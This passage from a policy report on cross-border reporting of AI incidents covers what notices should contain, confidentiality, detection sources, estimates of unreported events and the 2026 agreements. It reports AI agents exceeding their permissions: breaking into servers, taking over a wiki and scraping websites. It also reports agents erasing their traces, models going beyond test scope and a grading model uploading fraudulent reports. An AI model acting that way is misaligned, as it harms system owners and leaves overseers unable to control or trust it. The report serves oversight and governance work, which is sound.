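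4. If the agreement has a common body, it receives a short summary without the technical details.
5. The home government sends updates as it learns more, and then a final report.

Going through the home government takes time, which is why a ship's master warns the coastal state directly. A developer could avoid the delay by sending the same message to its home government and the affected state at once. The home government would still matter, because the agreement binds it and other states can press it to explain.

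The affected government can help by finding the owners of affected systems whom a foreign company might never reach. OpenAI's agents wrote on a German wiki for software developers, where researchers later found roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so an email to its administrator might have gone unread for a long time.

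The first notice only needs enough information for the recipient to protect itself.

| First notice | Can wait |
|---|---|
| What the agent did, and to which system | Why it did so |
| When the event began and ended, if known, and when the developer found it | A full timeline |
| Whether the agent is still active and the weakness still open | Proof that the repair works |
| What data or controls the agent reached, as far as anyone knows | A complete review of the damage |
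| Someone to call at any hour | Lessons for other developers |

The European Commission's reporting form already follows this pattern, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The initial report gives the likely cause, and the final report gives the definitive one. The form also records separately when an event started, ended and was detected, which would have prevented much of the confusion over how long Australia waited to hear about the Medicare breach.

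It is still unsettled how much a first report should include about causes, but the Medicare case suggests that very little can be enough. According to Information Age, OpenAI described in its email what its model had done on the server and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia confirmed the weakness four days after its staff saw the email, without needing to know why the model had behaved that way.

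### Protecting secrets and unpatched flaws

A notice that describes an unfixed weakness can also help attackers exploit it. Cybersecurity teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol, which labels sensitive messages with a colour to show how widely recipients may share them. Red limits a message to the individuals who receive it, amber to their organisations and the clients who need it, and green to the wider security community. Messages labelled "clear" can be published.

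A government could divide an AI notice in the same way. The owner of the affected server would get the technical details under a red label, other states would get an amber summary, and the public would get an account once the owner had repaired the system. If the flaw were in widely used software, the software's maker would also need the details early. Secrecy should have a time limit, or a government could use the label to hide the event indefinitely. Researchers who find software flaws, for example, often give the maker 90 days before they publish.

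Restricting the details to a few recipients matters because governments also exploit flaws. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work, and other states presumably make similar choices less openly. A rule that every working attack be shared with 150 governments would therefore be dangerous. The nuclear convention lets recipients use follow-up information freely unless the sender provides it in confidence. An AI agreement could instead restrict the use of technical details unless the sender permits it.

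Trade secrets should be easier to protect, because an affected state needs to know what an agent did on its server but seldom needs to know how the developer trained it. However, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues, citing the Biological Weapons Convention, that fear of exposing them can discourage reporting. The paper recommends that reports use broad categories instead of free text. It also points to European aviation, where reporting is compulsory but officials remove identifying details and avoid punishing honest mistakes.

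Removing names would conceal less in AI because there are so few frontier developers. Anyone who followed the news in 2026 could guess which company's agent had entered a government health-statistics portal. Anonymous categories would work better in a yearly summary of many events than in a notice about one.

### Why a government may stay silent

Sometimes the home government has nothing to forward, because its own law did not require the developer to report the event. But a government that does know may have several reasons for keeping quiet:

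- Disclosure could hurt a company that it regards as a national asset, or expose the company to foreign lawsuits and bans.
- Its own military or intelligence service may have run the system.
- It may have learned of the event by spying, so that a notice would reveal the source.
- It may want to use the weakness itself.
- Officials may be unsure what happened and prefer to wait until they are certain.

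Public embarrassment also affects the victim's government. Documents that Information Age examined show Australian government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready. Albanese told the public five days after his office heard of it. Five days is reasonable while engineers check a server, but the same worry could tempt a less open government to wait for months.

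### Duties that outsiders can check

Other states can check several reporting duties with very little cooperation from the government concerned.

| Duty | How another state can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a contact point that answers at any hour | Send a test message at night | Whether staff would pass on a real warning |
| Require developers to report, under national law | Read the law | Whether developers obey it |
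| Answer a query by a deadline | Compare the times of the two messages | Whether the answer is true |
| File a regular report, even if nothing has happened | See whether it has arrived by the due date | Whether it is complete |
| Report every serious event | No direct check | How many events are missing |

These checks do not require inspectors. The IAEA already runs exercises to test whether national contact points for nuclear accidents respond. Researchers have also used public documents to check reporting laws. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report with Chinese and British co-leads, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report did not consider military AI.

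*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) is more detailed and records individual legal provisions. Of its 105 records on serious-incident reporting, 27 describe a provision that imposes or recommends a duty, and 78 confirm that no such provision exists. Because the study also records when a provision is absent, a government could not easily pass off a vague strategy paper as a reporting duty.

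Finding one hidden incident can prove that a state broke its duty to report every serious event, but investigators cannot prove that it complied, however many searches find nothing. A state with no known omissions may have reported everything, or it may have avoided detection through luck or skill at hiding events.

### Victims' records and public archives

An agent that enters someone else's system usually leaves traces there. In the German wiki case, for example, researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings in early September 2026. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Its leadership had known about it for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

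Records held by third parties revealed more. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) used a web-scanning service's public records to trace agent activity back to at least 6 March, two months before the earliest incidents then known. It also reported attempts to hack three data providers, including an Australian government health institute. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described more than 200,000 requests that agents made to a US Department of Education website on 17 June, including a failed hacking attempt. The researchers told the department on 25 September, 100 days after the requests, and a spokesperson said that it had seen no effect on its services.

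*OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, needed only days to find agent activity on 55 websites. The sites included those of the FBI, the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency. Most of the data was public, so many of these events would not be serious enough to report to another government. But the speed of the search suggests that anyone who looked could have found plenty of evidence.

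These records have large gaps. Cable and colleagues could not rule out successful break-ins that were missing from their public records, and Asymmetric found signs that agents had tried to erase their traces. Victims may also not check their own logs. Services Australia apparently did not check its logs until OpenAI wrote to it. Even a victim who finds an intrusion may not know which country to ask about it. Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, despite similarities to its agents' earlier behaviour. GovAI therefore recommends rules that would make agents easier to trace to their operators and specify which data developers must keep.

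### Testers, security agencies and insiders

Outside testers can be the first to see what a model does. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, noticed unusual data transfers while testing models' hacking skills. It stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI six days after detection, according to OpenAI (2026). The institute identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the scope of the test, two involving an OpenAI model and 17 involving models from another laboratory. Irregular, a private testing company, separately reported that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website after a configuration error gave it internet access.

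Both testers found events in their own tests, so neither case shows that they could detect an incident inside a developer's building or a customer's office. Testers also usually depend on the developer for access, and a developer that expects bad results can withhold a model. A military laboratory is unlikely to invite a foreign tester.

Security agencies have better access to closed networks, but they share what they find selectively. Australia's cyber agency publicly names state-backed hacking groups, yet it learned of the Medicare breach from Services Australia. Anthropic, rather than a security agency, revealed the Chinese-linked spying campaign that used Claude in November 2025. Agencies are most likely to detect deliberate attacks by rivals because they look for them. They have little reason to publicize accidents in allied countries, and even less to publicize their own.

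Whistleblowers might fill some of this gap, because they can describe what a company knew and when. They have contributed little in public so far, and GovAI's list of who revealed the recent incidents does not include them. Some may have spoken to regulators or reporters in confidence, so their contribution could be larger than it looks.

Employees often have reason to stay quiet. Experts at a closed meeting in December 2025 wanted laws to void confidentiality agreements when companies use them to prevent reports of AI hazards, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*. California's law on frontier developers protects whistleblowers, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended. Such a law cannot protect an engineer in another country, or one who would go to prison for revealing military secrets.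 In secret military programmes, the only insider willing to talk may be a defector. Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who fled to Britain in 1989, gave Western governments an early inside account of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

### Company disclosures and incident databases

Developers hold the best records of what their models have done. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. One case can affect many organisations, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't prove that OpenAI was hiding anything.

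OpenAI also chooses what to reveal. In one published case, an agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website, but OpenAI did not name the government. No law required the company to publish most of these cases. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". Other developers could have had as many incidents and published fewer.

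A company that is willing to report incidents can also fail to notice them. Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but OpenAI found that this reasoning revealed much less in its newer Astra model. Automated monitors can fail too. In October, an OpenAI model that was grading an evaluation tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

Public databases collect incidents involving many companies, mostly from news stories. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The monitor also lists 5,312 hazards, events that might have led to harm. The totals differ so much partly because the two projects define and group incidents differently, so neither total measures how many incidents occur.

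News coverage is also slow and uneven. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for incidents involving self-driving vehicles. They warn that the AI Incident Database contains too few minor events and too many famous ones. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, reports that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. If a Chinese or Russian laboratory has fewer entries than an American one, it may be safer, or journalists may know less about it.

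### Estimating the number of missing reports

Independent sources can expose individual omissions. Researchers can also use them to compile their own list of events, whose overlap with the states' list gives a rough estimate of how many events are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a related method to deaths at sea that no reporting system recorded.

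Suppose that in one year states report 40 serious AI events, researchers find 30, and 12 appear on both lists.

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The states had reported 12 of the 30 events that the researchers found, or 40 percent. If the researchers' list is a fair sample of all events, the states also reported 40 percent of the total, so their 40 reports would imply that there were 100 events.

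| | Researchers found it | Researchers missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States reported it | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| States did not report it | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Nobody recorded the 42 events in the middle column, and their number comes entirely from the calculation. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance makes the estimate imprecise. A standard correction for small numbers lowers the estimated total to 97, with a 95 percent range of about 65 to 129, so the states might have reported anywhere from 31 to 62 percent of events.

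The main assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that an event on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. Famous events break this assumption. If an agent shuts down a hospital, the government will probably report it and researchers will certainly notice it. Both may miss an agent that quietly copies files from a small company.

Suppose 10 of the 12 shared events were so famous that both lists were bound to include them. Without those 10, the states reported 30 events, researchers found 20, and two were on both lists. The estimate for the less famous events is then 30 × 20 / 2 = 300, and adding back the 10 famous ones gives a total of 310. The table shows how the estimate for the same two lists changes with the assumed number of famous events.

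| Famous events among the 12 | Estimated total | Share that states reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40% |
| 5 | 130 | 31% |
| 8 | 184 | 22% |
| 10 | 310 | 13% |

The simple estimate would be too low in every row but the first, which would make governments' reporting look more complete than it is. It can also be too high. Researchers who search for events that states have hidden will find fewer that states reported, which makes the overlap too small and inflates the estimated total. Poor matching of records can have the same effect. Cable and colleagues found an attempt on an Australian health institute's website in June, and a government website that OpenAI did not name also lost its hospital data in June. An analyst with only those two descriptions would not know whether to count one event or two.

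Estimates of unrecorded events can be badly wrong when their sources lose records together. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) ran AI agents in an experiment where the true number of actions was known, and repeatedly shut down the systems that recorded those actions. When the estimate used two activity logs and a separate record of the final results, its 95 percent range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. When it used only the two logs, which had lost records at the same time, the range contained the true number in only 10. In related tests with simulated losses, some estimates were wrong and nothing in the output showed it.

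The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would be a poor pair of lists for this method, because both depend on the news. States' reports and a search of victims' logs would be a better pair, though still not fully independent. Analysts could also make separate estimates for famous and obscure events, if enough events in each group appeared on both lists. No version of the method can count events that have no chance of appearing on either list, such as an accident on a sealed military network.

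### Does an uncheckable duty reward dishonesty?

If nobody can check whether states report their AI incidents, a duty to report may put the states that comply at a disadvantage. A government that honestly reports ten incidents faces questions, lawsuits and perhaps bans on its companies' products, while one that hides its incidents and reports none looks safer. Over time the honest government may start to count fewer incidents as "serious" enough to report, or stop asking its developers awkward questions.

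Supporters of such a duty can reply that two other rules make silence riskier. The first requires states to answer queries. If Australia finds traces of an intrusion, it can ask the likely host states whether one of their developers was responsible, and each must reply by a deadline. WHO already sends governments such requests when it hears of an outbreak from other sources. A query is also less accusatory than a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. The second rule requires governments to report regularly, even when they believe nothing has occurred. A government that hides an event must then file a false report, which is harder to excuse later than an oversight.

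The earlier model of outbreak reporting gives an idea of how much this could help. In its basic case, a state was better off reporting only if the chance of discovery was at least 75 percent. If signing a false report raised the extra loss from being caught from 20 to 100, that threshold would fall to 45 percent. But in the two-list example, researchers found only 18 of the 60 events that states had not reported, or 30 percent. At that rate, a state would still be better off staying silent unless the extra loss reached 200, or unless better logs and more searching raised the chance of discovery. Queries and regular reports therefore probably need independent sources to back them up, although these numbers are invented.

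A government can also avoid questioning developers so that it can truthfully say it knows of no events. Regular reports would be harder to evade if they had to name the developers the government had questioned and give the dates. Even then, a powerful state may deny an event and accept that others will suspect it, as Russia did over the ruthenium cloud.

The reply seems strong enough to justify a duty to report civilian incidents, as long as nobody treats a low number of reports as proof of safety. It is much weaker for military systems, because a government can refuse to answer on security grounds and other states will rarely have enough evidence to show that it had anything to report.

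## What governments have accepted so far

Texts on AI itself are more direct evidence of what states would accept for AI than treaties on outbreaks, oil spills and chemical weapons. By early December 2026, governments had signed or proposed five that deal in some way with sharing news of AI incidents. None is known to require one state to tell another about a particular incident within a fixed time. The only one that both the United States and China, which host the leading developers, have accepted is a channel between them with no published rules.

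### Five texts and who signed them

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drew up the only treaty among them. The other four are political statements or proposals.

| | Council of Europe convention (2024) | US-China channel (September 2026) | Call for Control (September 2026) | Singapore's pilot (October 2026) | Paris Declaration (November 2026) |
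|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has accepted it | 20 states and the EU signed; only the EU ratified | United States, China | 22 countries and the European Commission | Proposal only | Nine states and nine companies |
| Notable absentees | China, India, Russia | Every other state | United States, China, UK, Japan and India, at launch | Participants not settled | United States, China, India, the EU |
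| Legal force | Binding on parties, once in force | Political | Political | Voluntary | Political |
| Trigger | None for incidents | None published | Serious safety incidents, undefined | Categories still to be agreed; near misses included | Serious cyber and AI control incidents; early signs of serious harm |
| Deadline | None for incidents | None published | None reported | None | "Timely" |
| Checks on states | Regular reports to the other parties | None published | Possible future body | None proposed | None |
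| Exemptions | National security, defence, most research | None published | None reported | Not settled | None listed |

The signatories overlap less than the common themes might suggest.

| | Convention | US-China channel | Call, at launch | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Norway | Signed | – | Signed | Signed |
| Finland, Netherlands | Through the EU | – | Signed | Signed |
| Germany, Spain | Through the EU | – | Signed | – |
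| UK, Japan | Signed | – | – | Signed |
| Australia, Singapore | – | – | Signed | – |
| United States | Signed | Accepted | – | – |
| China | – | Accepted | – | – |
| India | – | – | – | – |

The most eager signatories mainly use models that American or Chinese companies build. Even if these signatories kept every promise, the American and Chinese governments could still say nothing about an incident.

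### The Council of Europe convention

The convention opened for signature in September 2024. The EU became the first to ratify it, on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no other ratifications as of late October. France, Germany and Italy are signatories only through the EU, which signed for its members, although a Council of Europe leaflet counts all the G7 countries as signatories. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more parties must ratify, including three member states.

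Article 25 comes closest to a duty to notify. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about AI developments with significant effects on human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, but this exemption does not apply to Article 25, which expressly covers risks from research and from private companies. An agent's escape during an internal test could therefore fall within the article. But no particular event triggers the exchange, and each government judges what is "appropriate".

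Parties must also report on what they have done to carry out the convention, first within two years of joining and then periodically. These reports are declarations about laws and policies, so they would not reveal an unreported incident.

The national security exemption is broad. A party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities are supposed to respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all.

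Each party can either apply the convention's principles to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures" (European Commission, 2025). Norway chose the first option when it signed. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. A party must state its choice by the time it ratifies and can change it later. The convention always covers companies that work for public authorities.

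### How the exemptions came about

Different governments pushed for the two big exemptions, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews with participants in the talks. The EU wanted the rules to cover companies by default, with a right to opt out. American officials said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors, because Congress had passed no general AI law that would let them regulate companies. Canada, Japan and the UK backed the Americans, who largely won.

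The two sides' roles were reversed on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, while EU member states had just removed it from their own AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it. The Americans reasoned that a government with a poor human rights record, such as China's, would then have to accept limits on its security agencies or stay out of the treaty. This is a poor argument for a minimum obligation, which would achieve little without China, though it may be a good one for a treaty among democracies.

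Critics attacked both compromises. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), who called the text "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that it raised serious questions about whether it was legally certain and could be enforced effectively. During the talks, ECNL (2023) had argued that a blanket security exemption was unjustified, because European human rights law already lets states restrict rights for national security if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. ECNL also expected states outside Europe, which that law does not bind, to ratify the treaty. In Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group said the exemption would leave Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza untouched.

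Negotiators defended the looser text as necessary for more states to join. They also hoped it would last longer, like the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which is still in use more than two decades after it opened for signature. The United States would not have signed a treaty that regulated its companies directly, but the EU at least secured the requirement that every party explain how it will deal with private-sector risks.

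Two years of results give that defence only limited support. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, so the largest concession may have secured an American signature without making the United States a party to the treaty. A stricter text might have attracted even fewer states, but nobody can test that. It seems clear that the main negotiators agreed to little they were not already doing, which is the selection effect that Downs and colleagues described. EU officials knew that compliance with the AI Act would satisfy the treaty, while American officials wanted the treaty to match their existing powers over federal agencies. Companies apparently saw little at stake, since their attendance dropped considerably after the full draft came out in July 2023.

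### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said his government had proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Six days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*).

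The September announcements specified no trigger, operator or response time. They also left the scope uncertain. Bessent had spoken of threats to national security, while the joint plan covered "AI-related" incidents in general. Under Bessent's narrower version, an American AI agent that broke into a Chinese hospital's booking system might not count.

Both governments scheduled an AI dialogue for November, and Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*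 (2026) notes that this appeared in no written statement. If Bessent is right, this agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. These accounts add no detail on when one government must contact the other, which office would answer, or how quickly.

Earlier hotlines show why the operator matters. On two occasions the United States had a means of contacting China, but the Chinese side did not pick up. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

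Experts whom Lim and Kok interviewed were cautiously positive. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that the channel requires the two sides only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. He suggested named contact points, an agreed way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought the channel was easily achievable but questioned whether the two governments would use it. He also noted that companies had no part in it. That is a serious omission, because OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach before any government did.

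The channel is still encouraging, because it suggests that governments can accept a duty to stay in contact even when they are too hostile to each other to accept inspections. On 8 September, American agencies formally accused six Chinese firms of copying American models, which China denied. Less than three weeks later, the two governments agreed to talk to each other about AI incidents.

### The Call, the pilot and the Paris Declaration

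The Call came from leaders who mostly lack leading developers of their own. In the version on the Finnish president's website, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they cite AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" as a reason to act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, sets out what they want:

- Companies should test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks.
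- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN members should consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

The proposed body is the most ambitious idea in the five texts, but also the most tentative. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) also describes it only as a possibility. The request to share incident reports is firmer, though the leaders did not settle which incidents are serious or who should receive the reports. Compulsory testing would apply mainly to companies in the United States and China, whose leaders did not sign.

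On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot to put the second request into practice. He was speaking at an online meeting that Norway and Finland hosted for the Commission and 22 countries. Interested countries would agree on common incident categories and on what information to share, then look for a secure way to exchange it. In AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he says this would let them "test what works" before they consider a wider framework. He took the idea from aviation and wanted to include near misses that existing rules do not cover.

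Wong also suggested that small groups of countries from different regions lead the work. This would be quicker than waiting for 22 governments to agree, but a few like-minded states could design categories that suit only themselves. The proposal leaves open where the information would be stored and whether governments or companies would supply it. A pilot without the United States would probably have to rely on what American developers chose to share.

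The Paris Declaration includes some of those developers. Nine governments signed it on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. The heads of nine companies also signed, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI, but not those of Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. The United States did not sign, so OpenAI and Anthropic made promises to foreign governments that the US government has not made.

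The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) firmly states that its signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". In weaker wording, they then "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents". They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so they have not yet agreed that such a mechanism should exist.

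Even so, this is the most useful description of a reportable event in the five texts. The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches would both fit it. The declaration also covers "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include near misses. It does not specify who would receive the information, which could pass between governments, between companies, or from companies to governments.

Other promises in the declaration are firmer than the one on incidents. Developers commit to having a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to providing confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Governments seem more willing to promise domestic measures than to specify what they would tell each other in a crisis.

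### How little is in place at home

Governments can share only what they learn about AI incidents, and many have no rule requiring serious incidents to be reported to them. In the survey of middle powers described earlier, 78 of 105 records on serious-incident reporting were confirmed absences of a rule. The figure counts legal and policy records rather than countries, so it does not mean that three-quarters of the jurisdictions have no such rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which uses data up to 30 July 2026 and excludes the United States and China, gives a more informative breakdown.

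| Jurisdiction | Rules on reporting serious AI incidents |
|---|---|
| EU | Binding duties on developers, with fines |
| France, Germany | None of their own; EU law applies |
| Brazil | A 72-hour rule for courts; duties on developers in a bill that has not passed |
| India | Five provisions, none aimed at developers; two set a six-hour limit |
| Japan | Rules for public bodies and their suppliers |
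| South Korea | Voluntary guidance for financial companies |
| Israel | Provisions for organisations that use AI and for financial bodies |
| Australia, UK | Guidance that reaches developers but does not bind them |
| Kenya, Singapore | Plans or recommendations for channels not yet in operation |
| Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, United Arab Emirates | None |

Outside the EU, no developer in these jurisdictions has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents. Under the survey's definition, a reporting duty is complete only if it specifies a recipient, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 existing provisions, 19 specify no consequence and only six set a definite time limit.

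Governments' signatures often do not match their domestic rules. Canada signed the convention, the Call and the Paris Declaration but has no domestic reporting duty. Singapore proposed an international pilot before its own channel was working. India has signed none of the three, yet it has more reporting provisions than any other surveyed jurisdiction except the EU. Whether a government has signed is therefore a weak guide to whether it could carry out a reporting duty.

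The domestic gap may also matter less than the totals suggest. The survey covers only places without a frontier developer, which would receive more warnings than they sent. To receive a warning, a country mainly needs an office that answers and some way to find the owner of an affected system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), the World Internet Conference report, rates most of its 24 countries as relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. Most of those governments could probably name a contact point quickly, even if they could not assess a model.

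Many states could also use a reporting channel they already have. India's six-hour limit is part of its system for reporting cyber incidents, and under South Korea's guidance, companies report AI incidents through the system for financial incidents. An existing channel is quick to set up for AI, but it usually covers only the kinds of events it was designed for. An AI agent that causes harm without a data breach, a service failure or a suspicious payment may therefore not trigger a report. South Korea's guidance is broader because companies are expected to report as soon as they fear that a serious incident may occur.

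### What different states want

The United States has resisted outside rules for its companies under both Biden and Trump. The Biden administration kept those companies out of the convention. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A direct channel with China fits that position, because it creates no regulator and gives Washington information about the only other country with comparable models.

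Lim and Kok report that China says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it catching up. A Chinese official might suspect that a duty to declare large training runs would do that. A duty to report accidents is easier to separate from competition over AI, and Chinese researchers have already endorsed something close to it. In a paper whose contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, Qiao and colleagues call for coordinated incident reporting and joint response, although they do not speak for the Chinese government.

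The EU has the strictest binding rules, so it has the least to change, and it benefits if others move towards those rules. Reiners described the EU as attempting to "internationalise the AI Act". This helps explain why EU negotiators accepted a loose convention, since one with many members had no downside for them at home.

States that import their AI mostly want information. Wong complained that everything known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, while governments and businesses elsewhere depend on the models. The UK's position is harder to classify. It helped the United States keep companies out of the convention, missed the launch of the Call and signed in Paris. According to Stanciuc, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

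### Expertise and access in return

For many governments, a share in the benefits of AI is more urgent than protection from its risks. They want computing power, skills and models that work in local languages. Three of the five texts offer them something, though mostly in general terms:

- The leaders behind the Call want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
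- In Paris, the signatories supported making evaluation methods "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions".
- The convention encourages parties to help other states follow its terms and join.

The Council of Europe has gone furthest in practice. It offers all states, including those that have not signed its AI convention, a free method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights. About 100 people from 30 countries attended a training course on the method in June 2025. Hoxtell credits the organisation's outreach for Uruguay's signature that September and for interest from Brazil, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and Cameroon, but could not say whether there would be money for more training.

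That outreach came late. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate the convention, but none was African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers in 2025, after governments had settled the text. States that had no say in the rules may reasonably want more than training before they accept them.

None of the texts is known to guarantee money, computing power or access to a model. The ozone agreement's fund, by contrast, paid developing countries for specific changes. Sierra Leone's signature in Paris shows that a poor country will join without such a guarantee, at least when joining requires nothing of it. Few would probably accept a binding duty without one, since assistance was strongly associated with ratification in the environmental treaties that Bernauer and colleagues studied.

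### Discussions at the United Nations

The UN is the only forum where nearly all these states meet, and so far it has produced advice and debate. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first session set for Geneva in July 2026. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can summarise evidence on civilian AI but cannot tell governments what to do. American opposition even to an advisory panel suggests that a UN body with powers over reporting would have a difficult start.

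Leaders returned to the subject in September. The Call appeared as they gathered in New York for the General Assembly, and the Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. The Paris signatories later cited that meeting as part of the groundwork for their declaration. In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building but argued that the situation "requires practical solutions".

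### What recurs and what is missing

All five texts support some exchange of information about AI incidents or risks, the only element that the United States, China, the EU, importing states and at least one very poor country have each accepted in some form. Singapore and the Paris signatories both want common incident categories. The Call and the Paris Declaration also support evaluation by outsiders, but neither of the main host governments has signed either one.

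No broad group of states has accepted a deadline in hours or days, a named contact point, a duty to answer another government's questions, a duty to report military incidents, or a way to check whether a government has reported.

These gaps have different causes. When governments negotiated the convention, they considered binding rules for companies and coverage of national security, but powerful participants refused. Negotiators should expect the same refusals in future. There is no public sign that any large group has discussed and rejected a deadline or a contact point for AI incidents. Four of the five texts were less than three months old in early December 2026, and the drafters may not have reached such details. These parts of a duty are largely untried for AI, though many of the same governments already accept deadlines and round-the-clock contact points for disease outbreaks.

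## A minimum set of AI duties, tested clause by clause

Governments have endorsed sharing news of AI incidents but have not settled who must tell whom, or how soon. The six draft duties below fill in those details. They are an illustration assembled from older treaties and current laws, and no government has proposed them as a set. If the United States and Australia had followed them in 2026, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach at least 25 days sooner. But the duties would not require anyone to report psychological harm that builds up slowly among chatbot users, or an accident with a military AI system.

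### Six draft duties

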